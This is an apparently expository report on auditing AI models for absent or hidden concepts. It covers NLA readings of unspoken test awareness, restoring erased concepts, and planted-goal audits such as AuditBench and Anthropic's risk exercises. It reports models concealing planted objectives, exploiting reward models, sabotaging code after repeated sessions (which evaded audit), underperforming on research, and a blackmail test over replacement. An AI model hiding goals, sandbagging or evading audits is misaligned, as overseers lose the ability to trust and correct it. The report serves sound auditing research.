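Both class means are (0, 0), so a trained linear probe has w = 0 and gives every input a 50% probability of containing the concept. But the product of the two numbers is 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent, so a non-linear method that can multiply them classifies every input correctly.

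The guarantee also applies only to convex losses such as log loss, not to accuracy. In the same example, the linear rule "report the concept if the two numbers add up to more than 1" finds (1, 1) and misses (−1, −1), so it is right 75% of the time, against 50% for a constant answer. The difference can be larger. Suppose an activation is a single number. With the concept, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Without the concept, it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. Both means are zero, so a probe trained with log loss learns nothing, yet the sign gives the right answer 90% of the time. An auditor whose probe fails after the usual training therefore can't even conclude that every linear rule would fail.

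Whether the means are equal also depends on the mix of inputs. If (1, 1) made up 90% of the concept's instances in the table and (−1, −1) only 10%, the mean with the concept would be (0.8, 0.8), and a linear probe would work. The result therefore applies only to a particular layer, mix of inputs and kind of classifier. Two means measured on natural text will almost never be exactly equal, so the result is mainly useful when somebody has deliberately edited the activations to make the means equal.

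### Turning activations into sentences

A verbaliser can report a concept that the auditor did not think to look for, and could in principle read information that a linear probe can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a version developed at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation ĥ. Training tries to minimise

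‖h − ĥ‖²

averaged over many activations. As in an SAE, the aim is to rebuild the activation, but the information has to pass through a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latent strengths.

The verbaliser has never received an activation as input, so without preparation it produces nonsense. The researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise passages of text from the viewpoint of a model predicting the next word. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After this stage, the pair typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

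The two models are then trained together. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that help the reconstructor reproduce the original activation more closely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

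Reconstruction error can be low even if the descriptions are unreadable or false. To test whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, many descriptions contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several tokens.

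Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. They then trained an SAE and an NLA on general text at the same layer of this version. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but did not reveal the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The NLA's descriptions did mention this idea, even though its training text did not include the documents about those flaws. The NLA had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights may already have contained this knowledge.

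### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The most important use of NLAs so far concerns models that recognise a safety test without mentioning it. One test checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

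Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for test awareness in 16 sets of evaluations. They generated a description at each of 50 random tokens per response, and counted the response as aware if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. Another language model judged the descriptions and agreed with human judgements on 97% of a sample of 186.

Awareness measured this way exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those, the model never expressed suspicion in its responses. As a control, the researchers applied the method to 50 ordinary coding sessions and flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

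Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers also changed the conditions and checked whether the measurements changed as expected. When they added to the activations a direction associated with being tested, measured awareness rose in all six evaluations tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. When they rewrote prompts in 11 evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although several differences were small enough to be noise. These results support using the NLA to compare conditions, but they don't show that a measured rate of 20% means the model suspected a test 20% of the time.

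### Why an omission is weak evidence

The NLA also clearly underestimated awareness in the blackmail evaluation, where it measured less than the model openly expressed. This was the only evaluation in which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of its responses. Sampling partly explains the miss, because responses ran to thousands of tokens and the suspicion occupied only a small part of them. If 1% of a response's tokens carry a concept, a random sample of 50 misses all of them about 60% of the time. But even at tokens next to the stated suspicion, the NLA's descriptions did not mention it, so more samples might not have solved the problem.

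An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and the researchers consider it unworkable to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor of a long transcript therefore has to choose which tokens to examine, and a report that no description mentioned a concept applies only to those tokens.

The training objective creates another gap. Because a description has limited space, training favours including whatever most improves reconstruction. As with an SAE, omitting a concept that accounts for only a small share of the variance adds little to the loss.

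The choice of layer also affects whether an NLA reports a concept. In the altered Haiku model, an NLA at a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias. NLAs two thirds of the way through did not, although they often described the individual habits. The earlier-layer NLA's mentions peaked about halfway through its training, and the researchers couldn't explain why, so further training doesn't guarantee that an NLA will get better at reporting a particular concept.

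A model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a possible example, a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model might be unable to name the trigger even when another tool can detect it in the activations. The researchers don't know how common this problem is, and it did not prevent their audits from succeeding, but it means a probe can still be useful after a verbaliser finds nothing.

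An auditor can test whether a model uses a concept by editing that concept in a description of the model's activations, but this isn't possible when the description omits the concept. In one experiment, the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit had a stronger effect than a random change. The setting is fragile, and the result did not reproduce on the public version of the model, but the experiment still offers evidence that the model used the information about the reward.

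An auditor can also put a direct question to an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the audited model represents its situation as an evaluation. A direct question prevents the concept from being left out simply for lack of space, but it also suggests possible answers, and the oracle may guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, small changes in wording moved scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes invented confident explanations. An answer of "no" is more relevant to the auditor's question than a verbaliser's failure to mention the concept, but its error rate still needs to be measured.

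### The retreat from complete decomposition

These tools have become more important as two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long concentrated on breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words.

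Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less, and recent incidents have increased demand for investigations into why models misbehaved. An auditor can't count on having a complete list of features soon to settle claims of absence, though neither team's change of priorities proves that a complete decomposition is impossible.

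Marks thinks researchers who saw SAEs as a step towards such a list have good reason to be disappointed. He also argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions of it should already be useful. This standard is reasonable for finding problems, where one good lead can be enough, but not for reporting that a concept is absent.

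## Trying to restore a concept that is said to be removed

Developers claim most directly that a concept is absent after they have deliberately removed it. For example, concept erasure edits an image generator so that it stops drawing cats, and unlearning edits a language model so that it stops answering questions about dangerous viruses. The usual evidence of success is that the concept no longer appears in the model's output, but an auditor can go further and try to restore it.

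### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose a model computes a score s for a concept, adds a bias b, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If s never exceeds 5, changing b from 0 to −10 makes the output zero on every input, although s still tracks the concept. Changing b back restores the output. Because b is the same for every input, it carries no information about which inputs contain the concept, so that information must have remained in s. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies this kind of suppression in a small model with superposition and identifies cases in which the suppressed score remains useful and others in which no change to the bias can recover it.

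Image generators raise the same doubt. An edited model asked for a dog may produce a coherent picture without one, but generators also produce coherent pictures from meaningless prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes avoidance, in which the model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from destruction, in which it can no longer draw the concept.

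*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had the fact been different, for example if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. This definition is stricter than any of the four readings of absence because it covers facts in the weights that ordinary inputs never activate. The linear-erasure theorem implies that an edit can defeat every linear probe without removing the information. Deeb and Roger also note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, a popular unlearning method, even though jailbreaks still extract the knowledge.

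A restoration test makes a small change to the model or its input and checks whether the concept returns. Suppose it returns in 70% of models that still hold the concept and 5% of those that don't. A success then makes the odds that the model holds the concept 14 times higher, while a failure is weaker evidence of absence, dividing those odds by only about 3. Both conclusions depend on the two success rates, which auditors rarely know.

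### How SAE-Audit works

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to build such a test, called SAE-Audit. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns random noise into a picture over 50 steps, guided by a prompt. They tested six erasure methods on each of 13 concepts, for a total of 78 combinations. Five of the methods changed only cross-attention, the part of the network through which the prompt influences the picture.

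1. **Find eligible cases.** The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on a busy city sidewalk. A case is eligible if the original model draws a cat for the first prompt and none for the second, and the edited model draws no cat for the first. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough eligible cases. In about a fifth of all candidate cases, the edited model still drew the concept, so there was nothing to restore.
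2. **Choose where to intervene.** They ranked 38 blocks of the network by how strongly the original model's activations respond to the concept, and kept the top three. They ran the audit twice, with two ranking rules.
3. **Train the dictionaries.** They trained one SAE for each chosen block on the original model's activations only, so the edit could not shape its latents.
4. **Select the weakened latents.** For each latent, they measured the average difference in strength between paired prompts.
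5. **Add a fixed direction.** They combined the ten best latents from each block into one direction per block and added it to the edited model's activations.

The fourth step ranks latents by A(1 − R). A is the size of the average difference in the original model, divided by its standard deviation. R is the share of that difference that remains in the edited model, limited to the range 0 to 1. For example, if a latent's average difference is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, A is 4. If the difference falls to 0.2 after the edit, R is 0.1 and the latent scores 3.6. If it falls only to 1.8, R is 0.9 and the latent scores 0.4.

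In the fifth step, the edited model's activation h becomes

h′ = h + αv

where v combines the selected latents' directions, weighted by their average differences in the original model. The same v applies at every position in the picture, at every step and for every prompt. The researchers chose the strength α on one set of scenes and measured the results on another. As a control, they assigned the same weights, in shuffled order, to an equal number of other latents. They counted a combination as recovered if the chosen direction beat the random one in a paired statistical test and by at least 20 percentage points.

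### What came back

The table gives the share of test images in which an automatic detector found the concept, first with the chosen direction and then with the random one. It shows one concept from each of the four domains. A dash means there were too few eligible cases.

| Erasure method | Cat (object) | Monet (style) | Spider-Man (copyright) | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.06 |
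| ESD-u | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.00 |
| UCE | 0.76 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.05 |
| SPEED | 0.72 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 | – | 0.74 / 0.00 |
| MACE | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.77 / 0.00 |
| SDErasure | 0.81 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.05 | – |

Objects returned in 21 of 23 combinations, and nudity returned in all five of its combinations. Copyrighted characters and logos returned in 9 of 20, and styles in 5 of 19. All five style recoveries were of Seurat's style, and most other styles stayed near zero.

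Shi and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. For each combination, the table takes the better of two audits on the same test scenes. One ranking rule recovered 22 combinations and the other 37, and the total of 40 includes every combination that either rule recovered. Results on the test scenes also influenced some design choices.

They therefore rebuilt the audit for cats under UCE, fixed every setting, and ran it on new scenes. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with none for the random direction. This is far below the 76% in the table and falls short of the 20-point margin. Part of the drop is because the new test also counted cases where the original model fails; the original model succeeded in 21 of the 48. The new test suggests that the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

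The detector can also detect a concept in an image that shows only part of it. Some "cat" images contained only fur. When the researchers added "a pointillist painting" to the detector's possible labels, Seurat's score under ESD-x fell from 0.94 to 0.19, while the original model's fell only from 0.88 to 0.75. But for cats under UCE, human raters judged that 10 of 20 images made with the chosen direction showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, against 1 of 20 with the random direction.

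### Finishing a picture that another model began

Lu and colleagues used images as clues instead of directions. In one test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 generation steps and the edited model finished the image. Models edited with UCE produced the erased concept 4.4% of the time from an ordinary prompt, 42.7% when the original model ran the first five steps, and 62.1% when it ran the first ten. The unedited model produced the concept 78% of the time.

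The half-made picture may already contain much of the concept, so the test could be measuring what the original model drew. Gradient ascent, an erasure method that directly lowers the probability of the concept, provides a partial check. Models edited this way completed the concept only 3.2% of the time after ten steps, so a half-made picture is not enough for every model to complete it. But gradient ascent also made the models worse at drawing unrelated things, so the low rate may partly reflect a general loss of ability to finish pictures.

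In another test, the edited model filled in a masked part of a picture. A search for inputs that would revive the concept had mostly failed on models edited with the Task Vector method, but these models restored recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The classification scores for this test are hard to use because the classifier also saw the unmasked part of the picture.

Adding random noise at each step supplies no information about the concept, but ESD-x models produced the erased concept 30.7% of the time when it was added, compared with about 20% under standard amounts of noise. Lu and colleagues ran the test several times per prompt and kept the image most similar to the concept, which raises the success rate. When Shi and colleagues allowed their version a single attempt, it succeeded only 4% of the time across their 67 combinations.

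### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger took facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten and split them into five groups of 157. They retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. If the facts are independent, this retraining can't teach the model the facts in the fifth group, but it might undo a general tendency to withhold such answers. The recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% under all three unlearning methods tested.

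They also built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it made-up birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress them. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden facts, at least when they have been suppressed in this way.

Other experiments recover facts from less direct hints. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found that retraining on text that never contained a forgotten keyword brought the keyword back in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning was shallow, and less often when the unlearning went further. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained a Llama model on 10% or 30% of its forgotten facts and recovered a substantial share of the rest, from a starting accuracy of zero. Newer unlearning methods may resist retraining better. *Unlearning That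 Lasts* (2025) retrained a model for 1,000 steps on two of five forgotten topics, and the model then answered only 9 of 60 questions correctly on the other three.

### Did the intervention supply the concept?

The 5% in the earlier example is the chance of restoring a concept that the model doesn't hold. If the intervention itself carries the concept, this chance could be 60%, and a success would then raise the odds that the model holds the concept by a factor of less than 1.2.

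SAE-Audit is open to this objection because both its dictionary and its direction come from the original model. In a pilot, Shi and colleagues added the cat direction while prompting an edited model for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 with a random direction, so the cat direction introduces cats that the prompt did not request. When they instead added nothing from the original model and kept only the edited model's own activity on the selected latents, they recovered no cats.

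The direction doesn't necessarily contain everything needed to draw a cat, because it is the same at every position and step and so can't specify where the ears go. Some later part of the edited model probably still turns that signal into an image of a cat, which would be consistent with edits that changed only how the prompt affects the image. Shi and colleagues are more cautious and leave open how much information about the concept the edited models retain.

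Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a rise in accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that a language model had stored the answers. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about fictional authors, from a dataset created after the model's release. Its accuracy rose on questions about other fictional authors, whom it could not have known, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess.

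One objection to attacks that search for a prompt to revive forgotten knowledge is that the prompt itself could supply the answers. One such prompt had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or roughly 1,500 bits. Encoding the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, which would in principle fit. But the search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so it is hard to see how the prompt could have encoded answers to the rest.

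Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators set and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on the information that a test may add. Some models recover much of their accuracy even when the test adds little information. One model that Feng and colleagues cite scored 64.4% on biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after it. Fine-tuning on five examples from material the model was meant to keep raised its accuracy to 62.4%.

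### When nothing comes back

Despite the row of zeros for Monet, his brushwork reappeared, along with Van Gogh's and Kirchner's, when Shi and colleagues replaced the selected latents with the full average difference between activations on paired prompts. Averaged over all styles, this dense direction succeeded 37% of the time, against 24% for the sparse one. On objects, it succeeded 20% of the time, against 68% for the sparse one. A failure to restore a concept can therefore mean that the auditor chose the wrong kind of direction.

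The choice of latents also affects the result. For cats under UCE, with the same dictionaries and intervention size, latents chosen by another method produced 21 detections in 48 images, compared with 8 for those chosen by SAE-Audit. A stronger intervention might also have recovered more, since 31 of an earlier set of 72 audits selected the highest strength available.

Several methods of restoring a concept can fail even when another would succeed. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a language model whose score on forgotten material fell from 78.90 to zero. Rounding its weights, rephrasing the questions, adding a jailbreak and showing it five examples all left the score at 0.03 or below, but retraining raised it to 78.21. An auditor who had stopped after the first four attempts would have overestimated how permanent the change was.

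Retraining can also fail to restore a concept that is still in the model. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss facts that are hidden separately, for example each in a different layer, because training the model to reveal one would not help reveal the others.

### Comparing with a model that never had the concept

An auditor can separate information stored in the model from information supplied by the test by running the same test on a matched model that never learned the concept. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) includes this comparison in its definition of the problem, under which harmless fine-tuning should ideally not make a model retrained without the target facts produce them. Testing random directions can show that an effect is specific to the chosen direction, but it can't replace the matched model because all the directions act on the same edited model.

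Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, carry out the comparison for image classifiers that have unlearned one class, such as one kind of animal. Their test also uses no pictures of that class. They generate random activations, keep those that the classifier confidently assigns to the remaining classes, and relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten class. They then retrain only the final layer on these artificial examples and test it on real pictures. These are the average accuracies on the forgotten class for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes:

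| Model | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 33% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0% | 23% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 33% |
| DELETE | 0% | 95% |
| Bad Teacher | 1% | 96% |

The model in the first row had never seen the class, yet it recovered as much as SCRUB did, about a third, because features learned from other classes help to distinguish a new one. Only recovery above this reference is evidence of retained information. For DELETE and Bad Teacher, the excess is more than 60 percentage points.

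A small excess over the reference still doesn't prove removal. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same test raised the reference to 39% and Bad Teacher to 44%. A different test, using five real pictures of the forgotten class, raised the reference to 4% and Bad Teacher to 86%. Both models received the same kind of help, so the pictures alone can't explain the gap. An auditor can therefore learn something even from a test that supplies information, if there is a matched reference.

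The result of this comparison can also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on 20 examples of what they had unlearned. The retrained models produced forgotten handwritten digits less often than a reference model trained without them, but every model trained on faces produced the forgotten content more often than its reference. Each figure comes from a single run.

The main obstacle is the expense of retraining a reference model for every removal, which *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) considers impractical at scale. It instead restores SAE features in the edited classifier without a reference model, but this brings back the doubt about whether the restoration itself supplied the information. SAE-Audit faces a further difficulty because separately trained models generally arrange their activations differently, so a direction that represents cats in one model may mean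 nothing in another.

A reference is easier to get for invented facts, since any model that has not seen them will do. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen their made-up birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They had no such reference for the pretrained knowledge behind their 88% figure, so shared patterns among the questions could explain some of that recovery. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate for the invented facts was lower, at under 35%, so a method that removes facts added by fine-tuning may only hide those learned in pretraining.

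## Detection rates measured on models with planted goals

Researchers can score a restoration test on invented facts because they know which models learned them. Planting something known in a model is also the most direct way to measure an audit's sensitivity. Researchers train a hidden goal or behaviour into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what was planted, and count how often the auditors find it. If the auditors also examine models with nothing planted in them, researchers can estimate specificity from the false alarms.

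### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). As in the NLA experiment, the model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three worked out the objective.

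The three successful teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data. Between them, they used SAEs, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. Access therefore seems to have mattered, but every team that could use an SAE also had the training data, so the score doesn't show what the SAE would have achieved without that data.

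The game is also weak evidence about other models. Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%, and that interval describes only how often similar teams would succeed on this one model. The game tested only one hidden objective, and enlarging that sample is difficult because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, human auditors can't play again once they know the answer.

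### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to avoid this problem. They replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts afresh every time. The benchmark consists of 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

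The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing and trained the models on the rewritten answers. In a stronger version, they also penalised the original confessions. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting and two strengths of training against confession give 56 models.

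They then confirmed that the behaviours were present by running 50 scenarios designed to provoke each one. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama model did.

The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if another model judged that at least one was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of target model and tool.

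| What the agent had | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and the plain version of any of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without access to the model's internals. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling forces its reply to begin with chosen words. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes many varied prompts for the agent and returns all the results. Without the second model, the tools added nothing to ordinary chat.

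### What the interpretability tools added

The SAE tool ran the target model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 strongest latents at each token position. It then discarded positions where the latents had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the tool provided little benefit on any type of target model.

The SAE helped most clearly on the model with a planted bias against AI regulation. The agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, but it did so in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the SAE's gain might be smaller on a model they had not used.

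Generic prompts did activate latents related to AI governance in that model, but they can't be expected to activate every hidden behaviour. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the interpretability tools helped find this behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated employees of different companies.

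On average, the five interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On the two groups with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. A tool can lower the rate because the agent has a limited number of tokens and may use some of them following a false lead.

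### Why good tools help an agent less

Before testing the tools with the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's results, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion as a tool, the agent never used it. The agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the planted behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

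In other cases the tool distracted the agent. Petri is a program that turns short instructions into long test conversations, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 that looked most concerning. Agents that read these summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents that had only chat. They found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found withholding of information that could lead to animals being harmed in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations to make it more truthful, distracted the agent even more. The steered models often falsely said they were misaligned, and the agent spent its time investigating these claims.

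Agents also misread good evidence. One model became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a habit of telling people what they want to hear, so they missed the actual behaviour.

These results undermine the common practice of supporting a negative finding by listing the many methods the auditors tried. Adding a method can lower an audit's sensitivity, so the only reliable figure is one measured on the combination the auditors used. The gap may be smaller today, because Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best current models and Sheshadri and colleagues thought that more capable agents might narrow it.

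### How far a success rate is a sensitivity

AuditBench's success rates are only a rough substitute for the sensitivity of an audit that can end with "nothing found". The agent's instructions stated that the model had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether there was anything to report. It could also make ten guesses and succeed if only one was right. An auditor who listed ten suspicions about every released model would never report a negative result.

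The number of runs can also make the rates look more precise than they are. There are 896 runs for each tool (56 models with 16 runs each), but only 14 behaviours. Suppose an agent always finds seven of the behaviours and never finds the other seven. Its success rate is 50%, and more runs will keep confirming that figure. But an estimate of how often it would find a new behaviour of the same general kind rests on only 14 behaviours, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 77%.

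An audit's success rate also differs from the sensitivity of its feature search. For behaviours that are obvious in conversation, such as flattery, the agent succeeded reliably with chat alone, so its score would be the same whether the SAE had a perfect latent for flattery or none. Comparing audits with and without an SAE measures what the SAE adds to the other tools, but researchers would have to score the SAE search's output separately to learn how often it misses a concept.

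### The exercises behind a risk assessment

Developers use models with planted goals to support conclusions about models they release. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview might act against its developer's interests in ways that make later catastrophes more likely. Anthropic cites the 2025 game and four later exercises as evidence that its alignment audits can find such problems.

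| Model under audit | How researchers planted the trait | Found | 95% bounds on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with odd behaviours ("quirks") | Instructions in the system prompt | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Realistic variants of Anthropic's own training | 4 of 4 | At least 47% |
| Saboteurs based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Training to undermine Anthropic | 3 of 3 | At least 37% |
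| A model that sabotages code only after repeated use | Training in a strategy for evading audits | 0 of 1 | At most 95% |

The bounds are this report's own calculations from Anthropic's counts. For three detections out of three, the lower bound is the rate s at which three detections in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving s³ = 0.05 gives s = 0.37. For 7 of 10, the lower bound is the rate at which seven or more detections would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper bound is the rate at which seven or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. Three detections out of three are therefore compatible with an audit that misses most saboteurs of this kind. To show with the same confidence that an audit finds at least 90% of them, Anthropic would need 29 detections out of 29.

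Combining the four exercises gives a detection rate of 14 out of 18, with a narrower interval of 52% to 94%. But the exercises used different models and procedures, and Anthropic chose the cases. The combined rate is an average over that particular mix, and there is no reason to expect the next hidden goal to be a random draw from it.

These rates are for whole audits, in which interpretability was at most one part, so they don't measure how often a search of the model's features would succeed. The first two rows come from an automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator tests the target model in conversation. The third comes from an audit in which a person worked with an automated agent.

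Anthropic considers only one of the three missed quirks relevant to its risk assessment. The model with that quirk quietly did worse research than it could have, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. A model could use the same tactic to hold back safety research, so this miss deserves more weight than the other two.

In the exercise with four subtly misaligned models, the automated audit rated each as less well aligned than a matching baseline model. A brief manual review found seriously deceptive behaviour in all four. It also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four baselines, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them. An auditor without a baseline would have had to decide how much concerning behaviour is too much. A threshold low enough to flag the baselines would have flagged all eight models, so a positive result would not have distinguished the misaligned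 models from the baselines.

Anthropic reports benign controls for only one of the four exercises, the one with the saboteurs. The auditors flagged neither of the two control models. Two correct negatives show only that specificity is probably above 22%, but they are still useful because auditors who suspected every model would have failed this test. The saboteurs may have been easy to find because their training did not explicitly teach them to hide their aims.

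### The model that the audit missed

In the most recent exercise, researchers trained the model to put bugs and flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same file of saved notes. The alignment audit missed this behaviour even though the model did not lie about it, as the researchers had not trained it to deny the behaviour or avoid mentioning it.

Anthropic says the result fits its view that auditors may miss behaviour that occurs rarely or never on the inputs they use. It also argues that current internal use wouldn't trigger the behaviour in a released model with the same flaw, so the model would do no harm inside the company unless people began using it differently, for example with a new tool.

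This reasonably defends the narrow claim that the behaviour is not active on today's inputs. It does not support the broader claim that the model lacks the behaviour, which matters because companies regularly give their models new tools. The miss also shows that a good record on one kind of case is weak evidence about another. Anthropic writes that its audits had detected misaligned models in all previous exercises, but none of those used a behaviour that depended on the same saved file appearing in several sessions.

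### From planted models to a released one

In the April update, Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview does not have dangerous coherent goals and puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic calls a model coherently misaligned if it acts like a single agent whose misaligned reasoning influences most of what it does. Misalignment is context-dependent if only certain inputs trigger it. Anthropic considers its audits better evidence against the coherent kind, because auditors have many chances to notice a goal that influences most actions, whereas a model with context-dependent misalignment may behave well on almost every input, including hostile ones.

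This distinction explains how the company can miss a planted model and still trust its main conclusion, but that conclusion then depends on the audit's sensitivity to coherent goals. If the 7 of 10 result were a good estimate of that sensitivity, a negative result would leave a 3.5% chance of a hidden goal at the low end of the estimate's interval and a 0.4% chance at the high end, assuming a specificity of 0.95 and a prior of 5%.

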